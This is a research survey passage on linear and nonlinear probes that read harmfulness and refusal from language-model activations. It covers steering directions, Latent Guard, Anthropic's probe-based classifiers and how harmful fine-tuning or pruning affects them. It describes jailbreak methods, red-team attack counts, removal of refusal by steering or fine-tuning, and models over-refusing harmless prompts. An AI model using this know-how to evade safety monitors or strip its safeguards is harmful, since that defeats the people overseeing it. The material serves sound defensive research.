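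A probe can be nonlinear. The one in *Safety Beyond the Interface* is a six-layer neural network that takes the last token's activations at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When trained and tested on data from the same dataset, it achieved F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. The researchers left out WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts and used only its plain requests, so the 99.1% doesn't measure performance on jailbreaks. A six-layer network can also find patterns that no linear probe could, so the results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model stores safety information in linearly separable form.

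### Harmfulness or refusal?

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training texts. If a chatbot refuses every harmful training prompt and answers every harmless one, the labels for harm and refusal are identical, and the probe may learn to predict refusal. Researchers' names for directions also confuse the two. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" by subtracting average activations for 450 harmless prompts from those for 450 harmful ones, regardless of which prompts the model refused.

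Suppose the first axis in the example measures harm and the second measures refusal. Refused harmful prompts average (3, 3) and answered harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 2), so the probe flags any prompt whose coordinates sum to more than 4. It misses a jailbreak prompt at (3, 0.5), which the model answers, and flags a harmless prompt at (1, 3.5), which the model wrongly refuses. The probe therefore repeats the model's mistakes, as first-token scores do. Suppose the training data also included answered harmful prompts at (3, 1) and refused harmless ones at (1, 3), with each new group as large as the original group in its class. The averages would move to (3, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (2, 0), so the direction would again depend only on harm.

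In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used prompts of these two unusual kinds to find where three chat models represent each concept. A chatbot's software adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the turn and, in some models, the start of the reply. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of these added tokens. Both positions can carry information from the whole instruction.

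Removing the added tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 100.0% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B.

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and those of accepted harmless ones. They then scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

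$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The cosine is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their length. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful group.

At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful prompts mostly scored as harmful. Refused harmless prompts, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" (a question about a trading strategy), scored as harmless. At the last token added after the instruction, the results were reversed, with prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. This suggests that the models represent harm at the end of the instruction and refusal shortly afterwards.

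Part of the reversal may come from a change of prompts, because the researchers appear to have chosen accepted harmful prompts separately for each position. With the added tokens, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench, so many of the accepted prompts had to come from SORRY-Bench, whose requests are more varied. A comparison in Llama 2 avoids this problem by giving each prompt both scores, averaged over all layers. In that comparison, refused harmless prompts had low harmfulness scores, and many accepted harmful prompts had positive ones.

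### Testing the directions by steering

A probe can be accurate even if the model makes no use of the information it detects. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or remove it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives both operations for a direction $r$ of length 1:

$$h'=h+\alpha r \qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

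The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If $r$ is (1, 0), removal turns (3, 1) into (0, 1).

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. Their refusal direction is the difference between the means for refused and accepted prompts at the last token added after the instruction. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two positions and extends both directions to the tokens of the reply. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

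Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless prompts, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. A refusal alone doesn't show what the direction represents, since steering might have made the prompt seem harmful to the model or directly made the words of a refusal more likely.

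The "reply inversion" task distinguishes between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each prompt, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If the model represents the prompt as harmful, it should answer "Certainly", whereas a direction that only encourages refusal should make "No" more likely.

For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, although the comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They applied the refusal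 direction to all tokens because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for each model.

Results since then have been mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts were about five standard deviations apart in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments of Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those of Llama 3.1 8B. But when the Llama experiment was rerun with the size of the push matched and a random direction as a control, the harm direction reversed no judgments and moved replies towards "safe". A large enough push can disrupt a model in many ways, so steering results without such a control are weak evidence.

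*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and also finds that the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.10 at every layer. But harmful and harmless prompts were never more than 0.95 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed. Random directions are also almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a low cosine shows only that two directions differ, not that either one detects harm well.

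### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a prompt filter called Latent Guard. It averages $s(h)$ at the end of the instruction over all layers and flags the prompt if the result is positive. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to compute the two averages used in the score, and the harmful prompts included some that the model had accepted.

They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that each chat model had handled wrongly. Some were harmful requests that attackers had disguised by adding an optimised string of nonsense, rewriting the request to sound legitimate, or inserting it into a role-play template. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each guard classified correctly.

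| Chat model | Guard | Nonsense suffix | Persuasion | Template | Accepted harmful | Refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
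| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard's lead was largest on persuasive prompts, although it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them. Persuasive rewriting sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, while the other attacks more often suppressed only the refusal signal. Some of the misses may also be due to debatable labels. One prompt turns a request for a hacking strategy into a hypothetical exercise about preventing breaches, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still harmful.

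The last column matters most for false alarms because it is the only one with harmless prompts. It may contain very few of them, since Qwen2's scores of 91.6% and 50.0% match 11 and 6 correct answers out of 12.

Results on ToxicChat were much worse. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92.6% of safe prompts and 47.2% of unsafe ones. Latent Guard correctly classified 80.1% of safe prompts and 34.0% of unsafe ones with Qwen2, and 83.5% and 31.7% with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7% of unsafe prompts but also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones.

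On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to distribution shift, since many texts in the dataset are comments or statements, while Latent Guard's own examples are instructions. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the dataset, such as 50 from its "sexual" category, raised the range to 83–95%.

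The improvement may have little to do with harm. Detection of graphic violence rose from 20.8% to 83.3%, which is surprising if the new examples were all sexual. The new examples may have moved the harmful average towards the general style of the dataset, which would be shortcut learning. The reported results cover only harmful categories, so false positives may have risen too.

There is better evidence that Latent Guard detects more than refusal. When the researchers fine-tuned the chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Training on so few examples changes a model much less than turning a base model into a chatbot does, so this result doesn't show that a probe would transfer between the two.

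### Reading a reply as it is written

A filter for replies should stop a harmful answer before the user has read most of it, so it needs a score after every token. But the training labels usually apply to a whole exchange. Two replies about chemistry may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may then describe how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

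Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic addressed this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their linear probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector $\psi_t$ for each token $t$. It computes a logit $W^\top\psi_t+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned, and training uses the average over the last $M=16$ tokens:

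$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\right)$$

This smoothing keeps a single odd token from triggering the filter. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the running average requires storing only one number.

The training loss gives the most weight to tokens with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

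Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\ell$ is the usual loss for logistic regression, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the smoothed logits at three points in a reply are −3, −3 and 2, the last point receives almost 99% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
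| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

Softmax weighting barely penalizes the probe for giving the harmless beginning of a harmful reply a low score, as long as the probe gives a high score later. But a single confident false alarm in a harmless reply is penalized heavily. This matches how the filter works, since one flag blocks the rest of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the filters. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which was lower than the rate for their smallest separate classifier and almost as low as the rate for one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together worked best. Using fewer layers raised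 the rate.

The 1.4% may be too low because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the reply at any point, even after some harmful content had appeared. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which the WildChat threshold doesn't reflect.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. They estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

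The system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system scored exchanges without blocking them, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier run on every exchange. The combination works well partly because the probe and a separate classifier make the same mistakes less often than two separate classifiers do.

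People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system without a probe had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between one and two, so the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system more secure. The results do suggest that it saved much compute without making security much worse.

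#### Losing the signal partway through

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for Llama 3 8B, a harmful reply becomes harder to recognise as it gets longer and contains more harmful detail. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless request with similar wording, which made the test difficult.

They first trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect for plain requests but fell to around 80% when they disguised harmful and harmless requests with the same jailbreak methods. They then collected replies to harmful and harmless prompts under three jailbreak methods and trained a separate probe for each layer and token position.

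The early part of a jailbroken reply often contains nothing useful to a criminal. In examples from the three methods, real instructions began after about 16, 44 and 187 tokens. Beyond these points, the probes became less accurate, although the text became more harmful. Like Qi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of training examples in which a harmful reply turns safe.

Some of the decline could come from the method. Short replies end early, which may leave fewer examples for training probes at later positions. A token's activations also have to support the prediction of the next word, so the activations at the word "the" in the middle of a list may contain little information about harmfulness.

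However, probes separated the later tokens better after the researchers fine-tuned the model to keep the activations of harmful and harmless replies apart, so the decline isn't inevitable. The decline is also compatible with the low error rate of Anthropic's probe, which uses several tokens together and needs to recognise a harmful reply only once. But it is a reason not to judge a long reply by its last token alone.

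### One direction or many?

Hate speech, fraud and bomb-making instructions have little in common, so a single harmfulness direction may be too simple. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, data theft and racial hate. Each had ten harmful prompts, with ten prompts from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, as the harmless examples. To get a single verdict, they took the highest of the 55 scores:

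$$f(x)=\max_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability between 0 and 1.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average test accuracy was 0.90, but it fell to 0.65 on new data made up of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. Maths problems should be easy to tell from requests for help with crimes, so 0.65 is a poor result. It is an average over layers, and the probes detected harmful requests much better in the middle layers than near either end. Even so, 0.90 is probably not a good guide to performance in use. The researchers trained the probes on the activations of every token, and if they split the data by token rather than by prompt, tokens from the same prompt appeared in both the training and test sets.

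The 55 directions were almost the same. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared size. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' results, which came from the same collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with those for other categories. If Shah and colleagues' 55 directions had been equally long and had cosines of 0.6 with one another, a single direction could have accounted for only about 61%.

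The studies used different models, tokens and training methods, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. One possible reason is that Shah and colleagues' probes all learned features, such as style, that distinguish the harmful questions as a group from Alpaca prompts.

Other experiments suggest that one direction isn't enough to capture harmfulness. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still highly accurate, but with so few prompts, a probe could separate almost any two groups in thousands of dimensions.

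Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen2 by subtracting various directions from its activations while asking it whether requests involving hate, harassment or violence were harmful. Subtracting the direction for that category made the model answer "No" every time, as did subtracting the one for adult content. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so 52% of the time. A probe based on an average direction may therefore miss kinds of harm that are rare in its training data.

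### Probes without labels

All the probes so far depend on someone's labels for harm. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction using only the logical relation between answers. Researchers append "Yes" and "No" to each statement and train a linear probe to give each version a probability. If $p^+$ is the probability for "Yes" and $p^-$ the one for "No", the loss is

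$$\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small if one of them is near zero. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The statement's final score is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 in this example. Answering 0.5 to everything makes the first term zero, but the second term is then 0.25.

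Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied the method to harmful stereotypes in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired each harmful statement with a safe one on the same subject, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In some pairs, the only difference was the word "not". They then checked whether a probe's scores for the two statements were compatible. Their contradiction index is

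$$CI=p^+_{\text{safe}}\,p^+_{\text{harm}}+p^-_{\text{safe}}\,p^-_{\text{harm}}$$

If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and each "No" probability is 1 minus the corresponding "Yes" probability, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77 because the probe assigns a high "Yes" probability to both statements.

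A low index isn't enough, because probabilities close to zero for every version would also produce one. A second measure, polar consistency, therefore compares "Yes" to one statement with "No" to the other:

$$PC=\tfrac12\left[(p^+_{\text{safe}}-p^-_{\text{harm}})^2+(p^-_{\text{safe}}-p^+_{\text{harm}})^2\right]\times\text{sign}$$

The sign is negative if the probe rates the safe statement higher with one answer and the harmful statement higher with the other. Values near zero are best, but a probe that gives 0.5 to everything also gets zero. Neither measure shows which statement the probe rates higher, so the researchers also reported how accurately it separated harmful from safe statements. This requires labels, but only for testing.

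The researchers tested 16 models. Among those with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 0.625 at 52% of layers but reached 0.75 at only 28%. For smaller models, the shares were 19% and 1.6%. To check that the probes responded to meaning, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching between the two ways of writing pairs changed them by 0.03 and 0.07. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probes could not have separated them by its presence alone.

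These results show that some layers distinguish a stereotype from its denial, but CCS tests whether a statement is true or false. Many harmful stereotypes are also false, so the probe may be detecting falsehood rather than harm. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is harmful but true, and a request for one is neither true nor false. CCS would need a different question, such as whether the text is harmful, to work as a general harm detector.

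## Does safety fine-tuning create, move or hide the harmfulness signal in activations?

Researchers trained most of the probes described so far on activations from safety-trained chatbots, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show where the signal comes from. It may come from pretraining, because web pages about fraud continue differently from pages about gardening, and a model needs to represent that difference to predict the next word well. Safety fine-tuning may instead create the signal, because a model can't refuse some requests and answer others without telling them apart. Or the signal may exist before safety fine-tuning, which may only change how the model uses it, for example by connecting it to refusal.

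Comparing probes on base and safety-tuned models can test these hypotheses. If the signal comes from pretraining, probes should detect harmfulness in base models. If safety training creates the signal, probes should do badly on base models and much better on tuned ones. If safety training only changes how the model uses the signal, probes should be about equally accurate before and after, even though the model's replies to harmful requests change.

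### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a logistic-regression probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with the help of DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

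The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt missing from its training data. Tsatsos also computed a difference-of-means direction for each model and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUROC | Instruction-tuned: angle | Instruction-tuned: AUROC |
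|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The probes worked on the base models, which would be hard to explain if safety fine-tuning created the signal. They worked about as well on the successors, though small drops in performance are possible. The confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a drop of 0.045, and the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data.

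The base models may already have seen some refusals if their developers added instruction data late in pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did. Distillation from R1 is not safety training, so the instruction-tuned models are the more relevant comparison. Tsatsos gave them the prompts without the usual chat formatting, so the test doesn't cover how people normally use them.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety, and by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. The direction for length rotated more than the one for safety in every model family. Distillation therefore seems to shift the whole activation space. Reinforcement learning may shift it much less. In a preliminary run with models trained only with reinforcement learning after pretraining, the activations were almost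 identical to the base model's, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

### Why the ranking survives the rotation

A turn of 35° sounds large, but most of the separation between two groups survives it. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 4 standard deviations apart in the successor, and activations vary equally in all directions. A probe whose direction is off by 35° picks up only the part of the separation that lies along its own direction. Since cos 35° is 0.82, that part is 3.3 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a separation of $d$ standard deviations gives

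$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The rotation lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.990.

The same rotation lowers the AUROC of a less accurate probe by more. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.8 standard deviations, and the rotation would reduce the separation to 1.5 and the AUROC to 0.85. Tsatsos's probes are in this range, but their AUROC fell less than the angle predicts. Based on the AUROC of a new probe trained on each distilled model, the formula predicts that the old probes should score about 0.83 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.89 for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.93 for Qwen2.5-32B. They scored between 0.01 and 0.04 higher.

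The likely reason is that activations don't vary equally in all directions. Suppose the averages of the two groups differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.4) in the successor. The direction between them has turned by 35°, but a probe that uses only the first number still separates the averages by 2. If the second number varies widely from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons, even a newly trained probe would gain little from it. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is of this kind but calls the finding exploratory because it rests on four models. The instruction-tuned models did not show this pattern consistently.

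The angle is therefore a poor predictor of whether an old probe still works. Testing the probe on labelled prompts is more reliable and takes far less work than collecting a new training set.

### A ranking can carry over when a threshold doesn't

Tsatsos also tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources. OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, supplied 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The other 500 were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The base-model probes distinguished the two kinds of OR-Bench prompt with AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84, and a classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.64. Moving the probes to a successor model changed their AUROCs by between −0.015 and +0.053, so the transfer result held, but the probes were already less useful on the base model.

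At the default threshold of a 50% predicted chance of being unsafe, the base-model probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of these prompts may not be harmless.

When Tsatsos instead chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The model was the same, so this failure came from changing the dataset. Thresholds may also fail when the model changes. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The AUROC had barely changed, so the scores of toxic prompts probably rose too, which would mean the old threshold was too low for these models.

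New probes trained on the instruction-tuned models are some evidence that tuning creates part of the signal. On OR-Bench, they scored 0.752 for Llama, compared with 0.669 for the base probe on the base model. The scores were 0.815 and 0.702 for Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.871 and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no gain. But a chat model is likely to refuse many of the toxic prompts, so the new probes may score higher partly because they detect signs of refusal.

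### When the signal appears in training

Comparing a base model with its successors shows only two points in development. Maruyama and Pace tracked the signal through 39 saved versions, or checkpoints, of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chatbot. They wrote their exploratory report for the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it, so it has probably had little outside scrutiny.

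At each checkpoint, one study computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, using BeaverTails prompts as the harmful examples and Alpaca prompts as the harmless ones. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were still almost random. A model in that state can't represent harm, but it gives each token its own vector, so a direction can separate the two groups by their words alone.

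When a language model then reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 and rose unevenly to a high level over training. In another test, the harmless prompts were harmful ones with the dangerous content replaced by something benign and the sentence structure kept. The random model scored between about 0.5 and 0.7, and accuracy mostly improved during training. These harder tests suggest that the model acquires much of the signal during pretraining, whereas the original test alone would have suggested that the signal required no training.

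Starting at around step 80,000, less than a tenth of the way through the main stage of pretraining, a direction from one checkpoint worked well on later ones, including the safety-tuned versions. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but much less well after fine-tuning. Maruyama and Pace ran this comparison on the original test prompts, so shared vocabulary may account for some of the transfer.

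Directions from neighbouring checkpoints were similar, except for a marked shift between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version. The shift was nearly the same for every kind of harm, which fits Tsatsos's finding that fine-tuning moves many directions together. The directions for privacy violations and hate speech also moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction, so fine-tuning may have made some changes specific to harm.

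To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Maruyama and Pace added them to the activations of the finished chatbot. Directions from early pretraining mostly produced nonsense. Those from step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way, and those from after fine-tuning changed it much more. They take the last result as a sign that safety training makes the model more sensitive to these directions. However, they steered the same chatbot every time, so a change in sensitivity can't explain the difference. The directions from after fine-tuning may have had more effect because they partly represent refusal.

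#### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also add safety data before fine-tuning begins. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, they also scattered a special tag through harmful texts. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it, and used only safe text until then. They trained another model only on safe text.

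They then trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. Starting earlier made the two slightly easier to separate in the last layer's activations, and much easier when the data included the tags. The effect of the tags is unsurprising, because the model learned to predict a tag after harmful text and computes that prediction from the last layer's activations, which therefore had to encode whether the text was harmful. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, which could account for part of the difference.

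The models with the clearest separation were not always the safest. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started at 20% or 60%, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting at 0% worked best with a different decoding method, which drops candidate continuations after which the tag is a likely next token. Unlike ordinary sampling, this method directly uses the model's recognition of harm to choose what to write.

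### Recognising harm and producing it

A probe measures recognition only in the limited sense that the activations contain enough information to sort texts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, measured the production of harm instead, by finding and deleting the weights that support it. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect harmful replies from a jailbroken version of the model.
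2. Estimate how much each weight contributes to the likelihood of those replies.
3. Take the weights that contribute most, leave out any that are also important for harmless instructions, and set the rest to zero.

The estimate for a weight $W$ is

$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{harmful reply}\mid\text{prompt})$$

averaged over the examples. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. If the weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, then $I$ is −0.1, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful reply less likely.

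Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful replies, even under strong jailbreaks, by deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. The pruned models mostly kept their other abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Extra refusals don't explain the whole effect, because the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text when refusal was also disabled.

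The pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, explain why a request was harmful and tell harmful requests from benign ones. The researchers tested the last two abilities with written questions, and had to supply the start of each answer because the pruned models otherwise tended to refuse these questions too. Deleting the weights that support refusal left the models able to produce harmful replies. Recognizing harmful content and producing it therefore depend on largely different weights, so a probe's high accuracy at detecting harmful prompts is weak evidence of whether the model can write a harmful answer.

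Safety training seems to change how the ability to produce harmful replies is organised inside a model. In the tuned models, Orgad and colleagues could prune away much of this ability with little damage to other abilities. Pruning the corresponding base models did more damage. They then tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Up to and including supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect mostly disappeared when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning reduced harmful replies even without refusal.

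The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they disabled refusal. This is good evidence that safety training does more than add a refusal at the start of a reply, although it concerns the weights used to generate harmful text rather than the signal a probe measures. The pruned models also kept the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning them on harmful examples restored most of the ability, though some of the new replies looked like harmful instructions but lacked the substance.

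#### Removing refusal and keeping recognition

Harmful fine-tuning undoes much of what safety training does to a model's replies, but Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly changed the harmfulness scores of new requests. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, obtained a similar result with models that write code. After they fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models complied with 97–98% of requests in a set of harmful coding tasks. But probes on the last prompt token still separated 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones with an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers, about the same as before fine-tuning.

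Each version of each model had its own newly trained probe, so the results show that the information was still there, but not that a probe trained on an earlier version would have found it. A developer who wants to monitor a customer's fine-tuned model with an existing probe would need to test that separately. Even so, a model that complies with nearly every harmful request while its activations separate harmful from benign requests almost perfectly is strong evidence that behaviour depends on how the model uses the signal.

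Fine-tuning also substantially lowered the probability of starting with a refusal, but a high probability did not guarantee a safe reply. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on malicious coding tasks and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the probability of starting with a refusal was 0.9 or higher, yet in 22 of them the model began to refuse and then provided harmful content. The same happened in 52 of the 68 cases with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A score based on the first token would have classified most of these replies as refusals.

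Their defence, SafeHold, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. It adds two terms to the customer's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The company chooses eight harmful prompts in advance. On these prompts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}}$ is the KL divergence between the current model's distribution for the first token of the reply and the original model's. The last term is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a standard refusal, which trains the model to finish a refusal, not just start one.

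Across five models and three benchmarks, SafeHold lowered the average success rate of harmful requests from 95.1% to 23.1%. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Neither term directly constrains the activations that a probe reads at earlier layers, so these results fit the view that harmful fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognition and refusal. A 23% success rate is still far too high to rely on SafeHold alone.

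### Equally safe models with different histories

Safety training could also leave two models with the same behaviour but different activations. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy on harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts before giving it the same safety training. Both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so a test of their replies could not distinguish them.

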